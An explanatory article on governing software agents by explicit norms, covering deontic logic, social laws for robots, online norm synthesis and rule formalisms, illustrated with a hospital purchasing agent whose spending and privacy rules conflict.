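# Governing software agents by explicit norms: rules, conflicts, agreements and social order

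## What it means to govern software agents by norms

A software agent is a program that pursues a task on someone's behalf without a human directing each step. In this field, a norm is an explicit rule about what an agent must, must not or may do in given circumstances. Governing agents by norms means writing these rules in a form that the agents, or the systems around them, can apply, and deciding in advance what happens when an agent breaks one. The methods come mostly from law and logic, and most predate the language models that now run many agents.

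Computer scientists usually describe an agent by four properties, which *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) takes from Michael Wooldridge. An agent is autonomous, meaning that it controls its own actions and internal state. It also reacts to changes around it, takes the initiative towards a goal, and interacts with other agents. A program that monitors a stock of bandages, compares sellers and negotiates delivery dates has all four properties, while a script that reorders bandages every Monday has hardly any of them.

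A multi-agent system is a group of interacting agents. A normative system consists of the norms in force among them and the rules for applying and changing those norms. Boella and colleagues combine the two in a definition that much of the later literature repeats. Under this definition, agents in a normative multi-agent system can decide whether to follow the norms, and the normative system fixes how far the agents may change them. Boella and colleagues preferred this to an earlier definition that counted the agents as part of the normative system and gave them no control over its rules.

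### Why a protocol is not enough

If one team writes all the agents, it can build cooperation in from the start, but agents written by different companies may not cooperate. Artikis and Pitt (2008), in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, call a system open when outsiders do not know how its members work internally, the members need not share a goal, and nobody can predict their interactions. Electronic marketplaces are an example. A member of such a market may break the rules because it gains by doing so or because its code is faulty, and an observer who sees only the messages may not be able to tell which.

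The traditional remedy is a protocol, a fixed scheme of allowed messages. In the best-known standard, FIPA-ACL, every message is labelled with its purpose, such as "request". In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) call this approach clear and fast but brittle, because all the agents need the same predefined vocabulary and cope badly with anything its designers did not foresee.

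A protocol of this kind also leaves questions open even when it works. It can specify that an order may follow a price quotation without specifying whether the buyer's agent had the authority to spend the money, what a late payer owes, or whether the seller may pass on the buyer's name. A designer could add rules for all of these to the protocol, but it would then be a set of norms.

### A hospital's buyer agent

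Take, as a running example, a hospital that leaves the purchase of a medicine to a buyer agent. The agent deals with a seller's agent and a carrier's agent, and a different company wrote each of the three. A dose costs €28. Six norms are in force:

- **N1:** The buyer must pay within 3 days of delivery.
- **N2:** The buyer agent must not commit more than €10,000 without human approval.
- **N3:** When stock falls below two days' supply, the buyer agent must order 500 doses within one hour. (Later than N2, same issuer.)
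- **N4:** Sellers must not reveal a buyer's identity to third parties.
- **N5:** Sellers must give the carrier the recipient's name and address. (Later than N4, same issuer.)
- **N6:** A late payer owes a 2% surcharge.

Each of these norms looks sensible alone, but together they can conflict. Ordering 500 doses at €28 each costs €14,000, so N3 requires an order that N2 forbids unless a human approves it, and at three in the morning there may be nobody to approve it within the hour. N4 and N5 also conflict if the carrier is a third party and the recipient is the buyer. Such conflicts can arise even when norms are written carefully. The issuer presumably had the budget in mind when writing N2 and the patients when writing N3.

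### Obligations, prohibitions, permissions and what counts as what

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright held that a complete prescription identifies who must act, what they must do, in which circumstances, and with what force. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) uses his scheme as a starting point for software. N3 fits the scheme well, since it says that the buyer agent (who) must (force) order 500 doses within an hour (what) when stock falls below two days' supply (circumstances).

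A norm can be an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, which logicians write as O, F (for "forbidden") and P. The thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) still uses this notation. An obligation requires an action, as N1, N3 and N5 do, and a prohibition rules one out, as N2 and N4 do. N6 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it arises only once somebody has violated N1. On a €14,000 order the surcharge would be €280.

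A permission (P) leaves an action open to the agent. An agent may presumably do whatever no norm forbids, so permissions are useful as exceptions. For example, a human's approval under N2 permits an order that the agent could not otherwise place. Permissions are awkward to program. A designer can treat an obligation or a prohibition as a constraint on behaviour, as Boella and colleagues observe, but a permission constrains nothing, and it is unclear how a list of constraints would express, say, the permission to access a resource.

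All of these norms regulate conduct, whereas a constitutive norm makes one thing count as another. In Artikis and Pitt's example, a letter with a particular form of words counts as an offer. The hospital needs several such norms before it can apply the six on its list. For example, the three days in N1 run from delivery, so a constitutive norm must specify whether the carrier's scan at the loading dock or a pharmacist's signature counts as delivery.

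Constitutive norms also give agents powers, which are easy to mistake for permissions. Andrighetto and colleagues repeat an example about a priest whose church forbids him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless they promise to raise their children in the faith. If he performs the ceremony without the promise, the church may punish him, but the couple are married. The buyer agent may well be in a similar position. If any message with the hospital's digital signature counts as an order, the agent has the power to commit the hospital to €14,000 even when N2 denies it permission to do so. The order is still binding, so the hospital has to pay the bill as well as deal with the violation. A designer who stores power and permission in one field called "authorised" cannot represent this situation.

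### Making violations impossible, or answering them

A norm can be put into effect by regimentation or by enforcement. Regimentation uses technical means to make violations impossible, while enforcement leaves them possible but detects and responds to them, usually with a sanction. Andrighetto and colleagues give the example of a metro station that uses barriers to stop people without tickets, and a railway that lets everybody board and fines those whom an inspector catches. They add that the barrier is not pure regimentation, because a determined passenger can break through it.

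N2 is a good candidate for regimentation because the hospital's ordering system could reject every order above €10,000 that lacks an approval code. Obligations are harder to regiment, since preventing their violation would mean forcing an autonomous agent to act. The seller cannot make the buyer agent send a payment, for example. A direct debit would avoid this problem, but the agent would no longer control the payment.

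A designer should probably regiment N2, at least until the night when the stock runs out. But a specification that simply rules out illegal behaviour contains no instructions for the case where it happens anyway. This objection to regimenting every norm that can be regimented goes back to a 1993 volume on deontic logic by the computer scientists John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa. N6, for example, is useful only because buyers can violate N1. Some researchers go further and hold that a rule nobody could conceivably break is not a norm, only a feature of the environment. That dispute is partly about words. Either way, somebody in an open system will eventually do the forbidden thing, and the other agents need to know what follows.

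### Four things norms are meant to do

Norms have many uses in the literature, from security to electronic commerce. For a system designer, most of them fall into four categories.

The most basic use of norms is to prevent conflicts between agents and settle those that remain. In *Artificial Social Systems*, Moses and Tennenholtz present restrictions on action as a middle way between central control, which leaves agents little independence, and complete independence, which leaves them to resolve every collision as it occurs. Well-chosen restrictions prevent many collisions while still letting agents act individually. When a conflict does occur, a norm can settle it, for instance by determining which of two hospitals gets the last 500 doses.

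Norms also support agreements. The seller ships before it is paid because N1 and N6 give it a claim on the buyer afterwards. Researchers use the term "commitment" for this kind of directed obligation, which one agent owes another as a result of their dealings.

Norms also simplify decisions. Because of N3, the buyer agent orders without having to reconsider every hour whether the chance of a better price next week is worth the chance of running out. An agent that can also break norms saves less reasoning, because it has to work out when breaking one is worth it.

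The most ambitious claim is that norms produce social order. Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist at Italy's National Research Council, defines social order broadly, as any sufficiently stable structure or pattern in a group, whether it organises and reproduces itself through the agents' actions or some of the agents deliberately arrange it. Such order, he warns, need be neither cooperative nor good. If every hospital pays three weeks late and every seller raises its prices to cover the wait, the market may be orderly but the patients no better off. Anyone who claims that norms brought about a desirable order therefore has to say by what standard, such as welfare or fairness, and then measure that, because stable behaviour alone doesn't show that the order is desirable.

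The early case for this approach rested largely on analogy. Boella and colleagues reasoned that norms are central to human social intelligence and so "may be essential too for artificial agents". Their caution is justified, because people care about their standing with their neighbours, while a purchasing program takes its standing into account only if somebody has designed it to.

### Where the field came from

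The oldest root is deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, which took its modern form in a 1951 paper by von Wright. Research on artificial intelligence and law added a concern with rules as lawyers meet them, with many exceptions and amendments. The third root is the design of multi-agent systems. In the 1990s, Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed laws that would let many programs by many programmers coexist, and proved results about how useful such laws are for mobile robots, in *Social Laws for Artificial Intelligence*. Work on social laws generally assumed that every agent obeys, which Artikis and Pitt later criticized as a poor fit for open systems.

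These lines of research came together in 1999 in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. Conte, Falcone and Sartor (1999) argued in *Agents and Norms* that legal theory and deontic logic had a theory of norm-governed interaction but no model that tied its concepts together, while researchers on multi-agent systems faced the problems of how agents acquire norms, how they can violate them, and how they stay autonomous under them. In *Autonomous Agents with Norms*, published in the same volume, Dignum (1999) sorted norms into private norms, contracts and conventions, and sketched an agent that could take social norms into account.

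A symposium in 2005 and a series of Dagstuhl seminars from 2007 turned the study of governing software agents by norms into a small field called normative multi-agent systems. Researchers were slower to agree on the basics. According to the field's community site, NorMAS, many researchers develop their own ad hoc concepts because there is no unified theory, and the 2013 Dagstuhl volume gives three definitions of its subject.

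### How norms reach agents built on language models

In the classic systems, a programmer translated each norm into logic by hand, but an agent built on a large language model usually receives its norms as ordinary sentences. Bădică and colleagues describe the main ways of giving such an agent norms. An operator writes rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before any request. The developer has already trained the model to be less likely to produce harmful or untruthful output, often using human ratings. Some developers also write a constitution, a document of principles that the model uses to correct its own answers.

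Language models make it much more convenient to give agents norms, but less certain how the agents will interpret them. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) lists what an agent must be able to do with norms: identify the relevant ones, recognise compliance and violation, and decide whether to follow a norm in view of the consequences. The paper presents language models as a way to achieve this without hand-coding a rule for every social situation. A programmer can look up what counts as a payment in a logical rule, but Bădică and colleagues note that when a prompt tells a model to respect privacy, it is practically impossible to know how the model interprets the word.

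The alternative is a check outside the model. A few lines of ordinary code can check N2 by comparing an order's total with €10,000 and looking for an approval. N4 is much harder to check this way, because the seller's agent could reveal the hospital without naming it, by mentioning a postcode or an unusual ward.

*Springdrift* (2026), a system for running language-model agents, uses a fuller check. The operator writes the agent's norms in advance, and they stay fixed while it runs. Each norm has one of fourteen ranked levels, from ethical at the top through legal and professional down to aesthetic, and a force of "required", "ought" or "indifferent". In a worked example, a user tells the agent to send an unreviewed report to an outside client, bypassing the operator. Explicit rules compare the norms behind the request with the operator's norms, pair by pair. The strongest norm behind the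 request is a professional requirement, which ranks below the operator's legal requirement, and the verdict is "prohibited".

An auditor can retrace every step of that comparison, which nobody can do with a sentence in a prompt. The comparison still depends on whatever turns a free-form request into ranked norms, and a mistake there would carry through to the verdict. Bădică and colleagues expect robust agent societies to combine formally stated principles with the contextual reasoning of language models. The hospital seems likely to do the same, using code to enforce the €10,000 limit and a model's judgement, with some human oversight, to decide what would reveal a buyer's identity.

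## Choosing a small set of rules that prevents clashes

Somebody has to choose the hospital's norms before ordinary code or a language model can apply them. Researchers have mostly studied this choice in traffic, where a clash is easy to define as two robots or cars being in the same place at the same time.

Suppose four robots move around a warehouse floor divided into a grid. At each step, a robot can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. A planner that controls all four has to consider 5^4 = 625 joint moves per step, and with ten robots, almost ten million. If the robots follow a traffic law that rules out collisions, each can choose among its own five moves, or fewer if the law forbids some, and ignore what the others intend to do. The law's designer still has to consider the combinations, but only once.

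### Traffic laws for robots on a grid

A restriction of this kind is a social law. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) worked out several for robots on an n × n grid. The robots receive destinations at random times, and each robot's programmer does not know where the other robots are going. Moving to a neighbouring cell takes one unit of time and one of energy, but the first move after a stop takes more.

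The crudest of these laws needs no sensors. Every robot keeps moving along the same snake-like loop through all the cells. The robots cannot collide, because they all follow the same path at the same speed. But to return to the cell it has just left, a robot must travel the rest of the loop, which takes 9,999 steps on a 100 × 100 grid. The law also leaves individual programmers nothing to decide.

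A better law is possible if robots can see the cells next to them. It divides the floor into square blocks separated by one-way streets that alternate in direction. At a junction, the first robot to arrive goes first. Robots enter each block at a fixed point, wait for a set time, and then take the same number of steps to a far corner, so a robot that entered earlier always stays ahead of one that entered later. Within these limits, each robot can choose its own route.

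Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this law prevents all collisions. They also proved that a trip that takes t steps on an empty floor takes only about t + 2n units of time when other robots are present, provided that the grid is large and the robots are few compared with its size. A trip of n steps therefore takes about three times as long. Most of the delay is waiting, during which a robot can switch off its engine, so a long trip uses almost no extra energy. If restarting takes little energy, the designer can drop the wait and shorten the delay. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that robots that use little energy to accelerate might be more valuable than a sophisticated scheme for communication between them.

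### When a law counts as useful

Forbidding all movement would also prevent collisions, so a good law must meet a second requirement. Shoham and Tennenholtz state it in a general model, where an agent has a set of states and a set of actions. A constraint is a pair (a, φ) that forbids action a in every state where the condition φ holds. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action.

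The possible outcomes of an action depend on the law in force. Without traffic rules, a car that turns left at a junction may reach the new street or end up in a collision, which suitable rules would prevent. Tightening a law can remove possible outcomes but never add them, and an action that the law forbids has none.

The designer then picks the focal states, the ones that agents must always be able to reach. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that takes it to any other focal state, whatever the other agents legally do. A stricter law makes the outcomes of actions more predictable but leaves agents fewer actions to plan with.

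The hospital's norms fail this test, which the designer could have run before the first night shift. If the focal states are "stock is below two days' supply" and "500 doses are on order", N2 makes every legal plan for getting from the first to the second depend on a human's approval. A plan counts only if it succeeds in every execution, and these plans fail when nobody answers the phone.

### Why useful laws are hard to find

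Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed law is useful, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

Shoham and Tennenholtz's proof uses 3-SAT, the hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "x or y or not z". They turn the list into an agent that must travel from state 1 to a final state, with one step for each clause. For every variable x, the agent has an action "x" and an action "not x". Action "x" gets the agent past a clause only if the clause contains x and the law forbids "not x". The agent therefore cannot use "x" at one clause and "not x" at another, because the law would have to forbid both actions. A useful law exists exactly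 when some assignment satisfies all the clauses, so a fast method for finding useful laws would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

This is less discouraging than it sounds, because a designer looks for a law only once, before the system starts, and can let a computer run for a long time. Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that the problem becomes tractable if an agent consists of a modest number of components, such as a robot's location, orientation and arm position, and only a few laws affect each component. Rules about shutting windows then don't affect where a robot may drive. The hospital could presumably benefit in the same way from separating its privacy rules from its spending rules, but this would not help with N2 and N3, which both govern the same order.

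### Fewest restrictions or fewest distinctions

Often several laws are useful, so the designer has to choose among them. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, proposed two criteria, one of which is minimality. A useful law is minimal if no other useful law forbids only part of what it forbids. Minimal laws leave agents the most room to adapt when their goals or surroundings change, but a system can have several.

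A simple law requires agents to distinguish as few situations as possible. To compare two laws, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz group together all the states in which a law permits the same actions. One law is simpler than another if it merges some of the other law's groups and splits none, and a useful law is simple if no other useful law is simpler. Simple laws suit agents with poor sensors. A law might let drivers overtake on a country road if nothing is coming the other way, but at night, with weak headlamps, a ban on overtaking is safer because it does not depend on seeing the oncoming car.

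The two criteria can pull apart, as Fitoussi and Tennenholtz show with robots on a ring of stations. Under one law, every robot always moves clockwise. This is as simple as a law can be, since a robot need not look at anything, but it is not minimal, because a robot with nobody nearby could safely stop. A more permissive law makes a robot look behind it:

- If another robot is at the station directly behind, the robot must move forward.
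- If that station is free but the next one back is not, the robot may move forward or stay.
- If both stations are free, it may also move backward.

This law is minimal, but it requires three distinctions, while the clockwise law requires none. No law for the ring is both minimal and simple, because any law that distinguishes between situations can be simplified to "always move clockwise", and any useful law without distinctions forbids more than necessary.

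On a grid, however, a law can be both minimal and simple. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz describe one under which robots circulate along the edges and, in the interior, may move only up or left. Every interior move takes a robot one step further from the lower right corner, so robots at different distances from that corner stay at different distances and never meet.

The hospital faces a similar choice with N2. "Never order anything without human approval" would be simpler, because the agent would not have to work out what an order costs, but it would delay even a €40 box of gloves until morning. N2 forbids much less but relies on a correct total. Computers add up prices reliably, so the extra distinction is probably worth having. Fine distinctions suit N4 less well, because the seller's agent may misjudge which details reveal a buyer's identity.

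The problem remains computationally hard under either criterion. Even deciding whether a designer can safely lift a single prohibition is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. A fast method exists for the special case of two agents that each have a fixed plan. It starts with no prohibitions, steps through the plans, and forbids only actions by one agent that would disrupt the other's plan.

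### Finding rules while the system runs

All of this depends on the designer knowing the possible states in advance, which is rarely the case in an open system, where other companies' agents come and go. In *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems*, Morales (2015) therefore developed programs that watch the agents and write norms as problems occur. Unlike the agents in research on norms that arise without a designer, these agents don't need to be able to invent norms.

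BASE, the most basic of Morales's strategies, works in a cycle:

1. It detects an undesirable state. In the traffic experiments this is a collision, but the designer has to specify what counts as undesirable.
2. It proposes a norm. BASE picks one of the colliding cars as responsible, on the basis of similar past collisions or, failing that, at random. It then looks up what that car could see just before the crash and forbids any car in the same situation to do what that car did.
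3. It evaluates the norm. Cases in which a car obeys and avoids a collision, or disobeys and has one, count in the norm's favour. Obedience followed by a collision counts against it, as does disobedience without one.
4. It keeps the norm or discards it. BASE deactivates a norm when its average score over the last 100 evaluations falls below 0.2, but can bring it back if the same collision recurs.

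For example, a car might see another car on its right heading left, and nothing ahead or to its left. If the first car drives on and crashes, BASE can forbid driving on in that situation, which amounts to a rule of giving way to the right. A language model could do the second step by drafting the norm from a description of the accident. That would make the third step even more important, because a norm that sounds sensible may still not prevent the crash.

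Morales tested BASE on a simulated crossroads of 21 × 21 cells. Three cars entered at every tick, and at any time cars filled between 41% and 48% of the cells. Each car saw only three cells, to its left, front and right, and could go or stop. Each of those cells could hold one of six things, such as a car heading left, a wall or nothing. This gives 6^3 = 216 possible norms and 2^216 possible sets of norms, a number with 66 digits.

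In one typical run, with cars breaking the norms 10% of the time, the first collision came at tick 12 and BASE created its last norm at tick 309. By then it had 16 norms, and cars that obeyed them no longer caused collisions. In each of 100 runs at this violation rate, BASE settled on a stable set of norms. It arrived at only seven different sets, and two of them accounted for 81 of the runs. BASE does not search all the possible sets, so it cannot guarantee finding the best one, but at least in this small world it searched the right region of possible sets.

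It was much less robust to disobedience. The share of stable runs fell at a violation rate of 20%, and above 30% no run settled. Morales attributes this to scores that fluctuate around the threshold. BASE drops a norm after a few bad evaluations, then reinstates it when the collision it had prevented happens again. But BASE needs some disobedience, because it learns that a norm is unnecessary only when cars break it without colliding. If the hospital regimented every norm from the start, it would never get that evidence.

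Learning norms from records instead of live traffic is still computationally hard. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that creating and revising norms from data are both NP-complete. It leaves approximate norms, which would misjudge some of the recorded behaviour, to future work.

### Shorter and less restrictive sets

BASE's 16 norms were effective, meaning that they prevented collisions, but the cars needed fewer. Six were variants of giving way to the left, five were variants of giving way to the right, and the other five told cars to keep their distance. Morales's later strategies also aim for compactness and liberality. Compactness means having few norms with few conditions, so that agents can reason about them with little computation. Liberality means restricting agents no more than necessary. Compactness roughly matches simplicity, and liberality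 roughly matches minimality, although Morales swaps those two names when reviewing the earlier work.

IRON merges specific norms into general ones to keep the set small. It does this conservatively, adopting a norm such as "give way to emergency vehicles" only after separate norms for ambulances, police cars and fire engines have all performed well. SIMON generalises more readily and revises general norms that turn out to be too broad, an approach Morales calls optimistic.

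In the crossroads example, Morales suggests that a single norm, "stop if a car is coming from the left", could replace the six left-hand variants. That norm covers 36 of the 216 possible situations, since the front and right cells can each hold six things, but BASE had created norms for only six of the 36. A conservative strategy would presumably require more collisions before adopting the general norm. An optimistic strategy can protect cars in situations that have not yet arisen, but it may also stop cars that were in no danger.

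Merging norms does not by itself make a set more liberal. Cars, for example, need to give way to only one side, left or right. BASE cannot detect that having both norms is unnecessary, because it evaluates each norm separately and each looks valuable. LION, which aims for a set that is effective, compact and liberal, also searches for norms that can substitute for each other, so that it can drop one.

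Morales also tried the approach in a simulated online community, where users' complaints about content replaced collisions. Purchasing would be harder because BASE assumes that a problem is caused by a visible action in the step immediately before it. If a supplier refuses to ship in May because the hospital paid late in March, BASE would forbid whatever the buyer agent did just before the refusal.

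### Blocked goals, rare states and disobedience

A set of rules can prevent every clash and still fail because it stops agents from doing their work. Morales gives the example of the norm "remain stopped forever". Suppose it applies 100 times, and cars obey it 90 times and break it ten times, all without a collision. The ten harmless violations suggest that the norm is pointless, but BASE combines the evidence from obeying and breaking it into one score, which comes to about 0.9, far above the threshold of 0.2. IRON avoids this problem by scoring effectiveness and necessity separately. Shoham and Tennenholtz's requirement that agents can reach every focal state would rule the norm out from the start, provided that the designer listed the cars' destinations as focal states.

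Rules can also miss rare states. A run of BASE counts as finished after 5,000 ticks without a change to the norms or a collision that no norm covers. If a type of collision happens once in 10,000 ticks on average, there is about a 61% chance that it will not occur in those 5,000 ticks. And BASE can respond to a new type of collision only after it has happened once. This is harmless in a simulation, but a hospital that learned its rule about emergency orders this way would first have to run out of a medicine, so it should start by learning on simulated orders.

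Designing the law in advance avoids the waiting, but the proofs cover only the states that the designer included. For example, the clockwise law for the ring is safe as long as every robot works, but if one breaks down, the law requires the robot behind to drive into it.

Finally, the proofs hold only if everybody obeys, and Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) later pointed out that when different designers build the agents, some of them might consider a law irrational. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) tried to find norms that agents would choose to obey. In their framework, norms that serve the agents well spread through the population and the others die out, so the surviving norms are ones a rational agent would follow. They tested this in simulated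 traffic, a favourable case because no driver gains from a crash. By contrast, a seller that can make money by passing on its customers' names has a reason to break N4, even if the designer chose it well.

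## Writing the rules in a form an agent can reason with

Before software can apply a norm written in English, such as "the buyer must pay within 3 days of delivery", somebody has to spell out what the sentence leaves unsaid and write the result in a notation a program can reason with. The choice of notation matters because the best-known logic of obligation fails when a buyer pays late.

### What a norm has to state

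Von Wright's scheme of who, what, circumstances and force is enough to understand a norm, but not quite enough to run one. A program needs to know:

- the addressee, who has to comply
- the issuer, whose authority may matter if two norms conflict
- the condition under which the norm applies
- the act, and whether the norm requires, forbids or permits it
- the deadline, since an agent that has not acted yet could otherwise always claim that it still will
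- the consequence of a violation

The hospital's norms leave out some items on this list. N1 lacks only an issuer, if N6 counts as its consequence. N6 has no deadline, so a late payer could put off the surcharge forever without violating anything. N2 needs no deadline because it is a prohibition, but it doesn't specify what happens if the agent overspends.

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) adds exceptions and implicit facts to what a translator should extract. One of its traffic rules forbids drivers from using the oncoming lane to overtake on a road with a solid white line. The rule doesn't state that the line separates opposing traffic, because every driver knows it, but a program needs that fact to apply the rule. Readers of N1 similarly have to know that "pay" means pay the full price, and N1 doesn't specify whether weekends count towards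 the three days.

### Standard deontic logic and Chisholm's example

Standard deontic logic, which grew out of von Wright's 1951 paper, adds one operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic. O(x) means that x is obligatory. Two other operators are defined from O, using ¬ for "not". F(x), meaning x is forbidden, holds if O(¬x) does, and P(x), meaning x is permitted, holds if O(¬x) does not. *Logic and Games of Norms* (Sun, 2016) gives the usual possible-worlds semantics, in which O(x) is true in a world if x is true in every world related to it. The related worlds can be thought of as those where everybody behaves properly.

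Two axioms do most of the work:

- K: O(x → y) → (O(x) → O(y)). If it ought to be that x implies y, and x is obligatory, then so is y.
- D: O(x) → ¬O(¬x). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

A further rule makes every logical truth obligatory, which is odd but mostly harmless.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm found a story that this logic cannot represent. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. These four sentences are consistent in English, and none follows from the others.

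The hospital can end up in the same position. Let p mean that the buyer pays within 3 days and q that it pays exactly €14,000, without a surcharge:

1. O(p): the buyer ought to pay on time.
2. O(p → q): it ought to be that if the buyer pays on time, it pays exactly €14,000.
3. ¬p → O(¬q): if the buyer doesn't pay on time, it ought not to pay exactly €14,000, because it owes €14,280.
4. ¬p: the buyer doesn't pay on time.

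Braga, Haeulser and Santos (2017) derive a contradiction from Chisholm's sentences in *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective*. By axiom K, O(p → q) implies O(p) → O(q), and since O(p) is given, O(q) follows. The sentences ¬p and ¬p → O(¬q) also give O(¬q). The buyer is therefore obliged both to pay exactly €14,000 and not to pay that amount, which axiom D rules out. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned this way could derive any obligation for the buyer, such as ordering a million doses.

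Rewriting the sentences doesn't help much. If the second becomes p → O(q), it follows trivially from p being false, and so does "if the buyer pays on time, it must also pay the seller's rent". If the third becomes O(¬p → ¬q), it follows from O(p) alone and no longer determines what a late payer must do. Logicians have proposed many repairs. In 1969, for example, Bengt Hansson introduced conditional obligations based on a ranking of better and worse worlds.

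Such cases are common among agents. Braga and colleagues construct one from the Contract Net, a standard protocol in which an agent announces a task and others bid for it. In their example, one norm requires every agent to bid, another covers what follows if an agent doesn't, and one agent fails to bid. Any system that relies on sanctions has norms of this kind, because a sanction becomes due after a violation.

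### Input/output logic: norms as rules without truth values

Another, more basic objection to standard deontic logic is that an instruction such as "Pay within 3 days" is neither true nor false, so it is unclear what it means to combine it with facts in a single formula. Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre proposed in 2000, keeps instructions separate from facts. It represents a norm as a pair (condition, obligation), and a set of norms takes facts as input and returns obligations as output.

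N1 and N6 become:

- N1: (delivered, pay_in_3_days)
- N6: (delivered ∧ ¬pay_in_3_days, surcharge)

Suppose the medicine has arrived and three days have passed without payment. The input is delivered ∧ ¬pay_in_3_days, which matches the condition of N6, so the output contains the surcharge. N1 still applies, because it covers all deliveries, including those followed by late payment, so the output also contains pay_in_3_days. This doesn't contradict ¬pay_in_3_days, because one is in the output and the other in the input. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) represents a violation as an input whose opposite is in the output.

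*Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas, 2023) describes the four original versions of input/output logic, which differ in their rules for deriving new pairs of conditions and obligations. All four let a program strengthen a condition, weaken an obligation, or join two obligations that have the same condition. OUT₁ has only these rules and a trivial axiom. OUT₂ adds reasoning by cases: if the seller must insure a parcel that goes by road and must insure one that goes by air, it must insure one that goes by either. OUT₃ instead adds the ability to reuse outputs as inputs, and OUT₄ has both additions.

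Reusing outputs is convenient, but it brings Chisholm's problem back. His norms, written as pairs, are (always, p), (p, q) and (¬p, ¬q). Given ¬p, OUT₁ returns p and ¬q, so the late buyer has violated its duty to pay on time and must pay something other than €14,000. OUT₃ also combines (always, p) with (p, q) to get (always, q), as if the buyer had paid on time, so its output again contains both q and ¬q. A designer who wants to reuse outputs therefore needs a constrained version of the logic, which uses the largest subsets of the norms whose output stays consistent.

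### Defeasible deontic logic: rules with exceptions and reparations

Lawyers usually state a general rule first and its exceptions later, and defeasible deontic logic has the same structure. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, write a rule as

r: a₁, …, aₙ ⇒ c

where r is the rule's name, the a's are its premises and c is its conclusion. Premises and conclusions can be plain facts or their negations, or carry one of the operators [O], [F] and [P]. A separate list, the superiority relation, records which rule wins if two conflict.

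To prove a conclusion, a program needs a rule for it whose premises hold. For each rule that supports the opposite conclusion, the program must also show that the rule doesn't apply or that a superior rule defeats it. If it can't, it doesn't draw the conclusion, so a conflict between two rules doesn't make everything else provable.

The logic also has an operator for contrary-to-duty obligations, ⊗, which Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo introduced. The expression "a ⊗ b" means that a is obligatory, and that if the agent violates this obligation, b becomes obligatory and makes up for the violation. A chain can have more links, such as a second surcharge after a month. N1 and N6 fit into a single rule, and a constitutive norm defines delivery:

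```
c1: signed_by_pharmacist(X) ⇒ delivered(X)
n1: delivered(X) ⇒ [O] pay_in_3_days(X) ⊗ pay_with_surcharge(X)
```

Suppose the pharmacist has signed for order 17 and the buyer has not paid in time. Rule c1 gives delivered(17), because no rule supports the opposite. Rule n1 then gives an obligation to pay within 3 days. The buyer violated it, so the program moves along the chain and concludes [O] pay_with_surcharge(17).

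The last link in the chain has to require payment of the full €14,280. N6 mentions only a surcharge of 2%, but if the chain ended in "pay the surcharge", a buyer who sent €280 and never paid the €14,000 would count as having made amends. The last link also needs a deadline, which N6 lacks and only the issuer can supply.

Keeping c1 separate from n1 makes the definition of delivery easier to change. If the hospital decides that medicine arriving warm does not count as delivered, it adds a rule with that conclusion and ranks it above c1. The payment rule and any other rules that depend on delivery, such as one for the start of a warranty, stay the same.

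### The event calculus: norms that change over time

In the rules above, "pay_in_3_days" is only a label, so another program has to track the time and report whether the buyer paid. The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot published in 1986, represents time directly. It describes the world with fluents, which are properties whose values can change. A fluent keeps its value until an event changes it. Alexander Artikis, Sergot and Jeremy Pitt used the event calculus to specify societies of agents, with fluents for what each agent is permitted to do (per), is obliged to do (obl) and has the institutional power to do (pow).

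A simplified version of the hospital's rules could look like this, where T is a point in time:

```
holdsAt(pow(A, sign(D)), T)  ←  holdsAt(role(A, pharmacist), T)

initiates(sign(A, D), delivered(D), T)  ←  holdsAt(pow(A, sign(D)), T)

initiates(sign(A, D), obl(buyer, pay(D)), T)  ←  holdsAt(pow(A, sign(D)), T)

terminates(pay(buyer, D), obl(buyer, pay(D)), T)

initiates(timeout(D), obl(buyer, surcharge(D)), T)  ←  holdsAt(obl(buyer, pay(D)), T)
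```

The first two rules are the constitutive norm for delivery. A pharmacist has the power to sign for a delivery D, and a signature by somebody with that power makes D count as delivered. A clock produces the event "timeout" three days after such a signature.

Suppose a pharmacist signs at 10:00 on Monday. From then on, the buyer is obliged to pay. If no payment arrives, that obligation still holds at 10:00 on Thursday, when the timeout adds an obligation to pay the surcharge. If the buyer pays on Wednesday, the obligation ends and the timeout has no effect. If a porter signs instead, the three days never begin, because a porter lacks the power.

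Power and permission stay separate. The hospital might remove pharmacists' permission to sign until they have counted the boxes. A pharmacist who signed too early would break that rule, but the delivery would still be valid and the buyer would still have to pay.

### What the reasoning costs

The formalisms also differ in how much computation they need. In standard deontic logic, deciding whether a formula follows from others is PSPACE-complete if obligations can appear inside other obligations. PSPACE-complete problems are believed to be harder in the worst case than any NP-complete problem.

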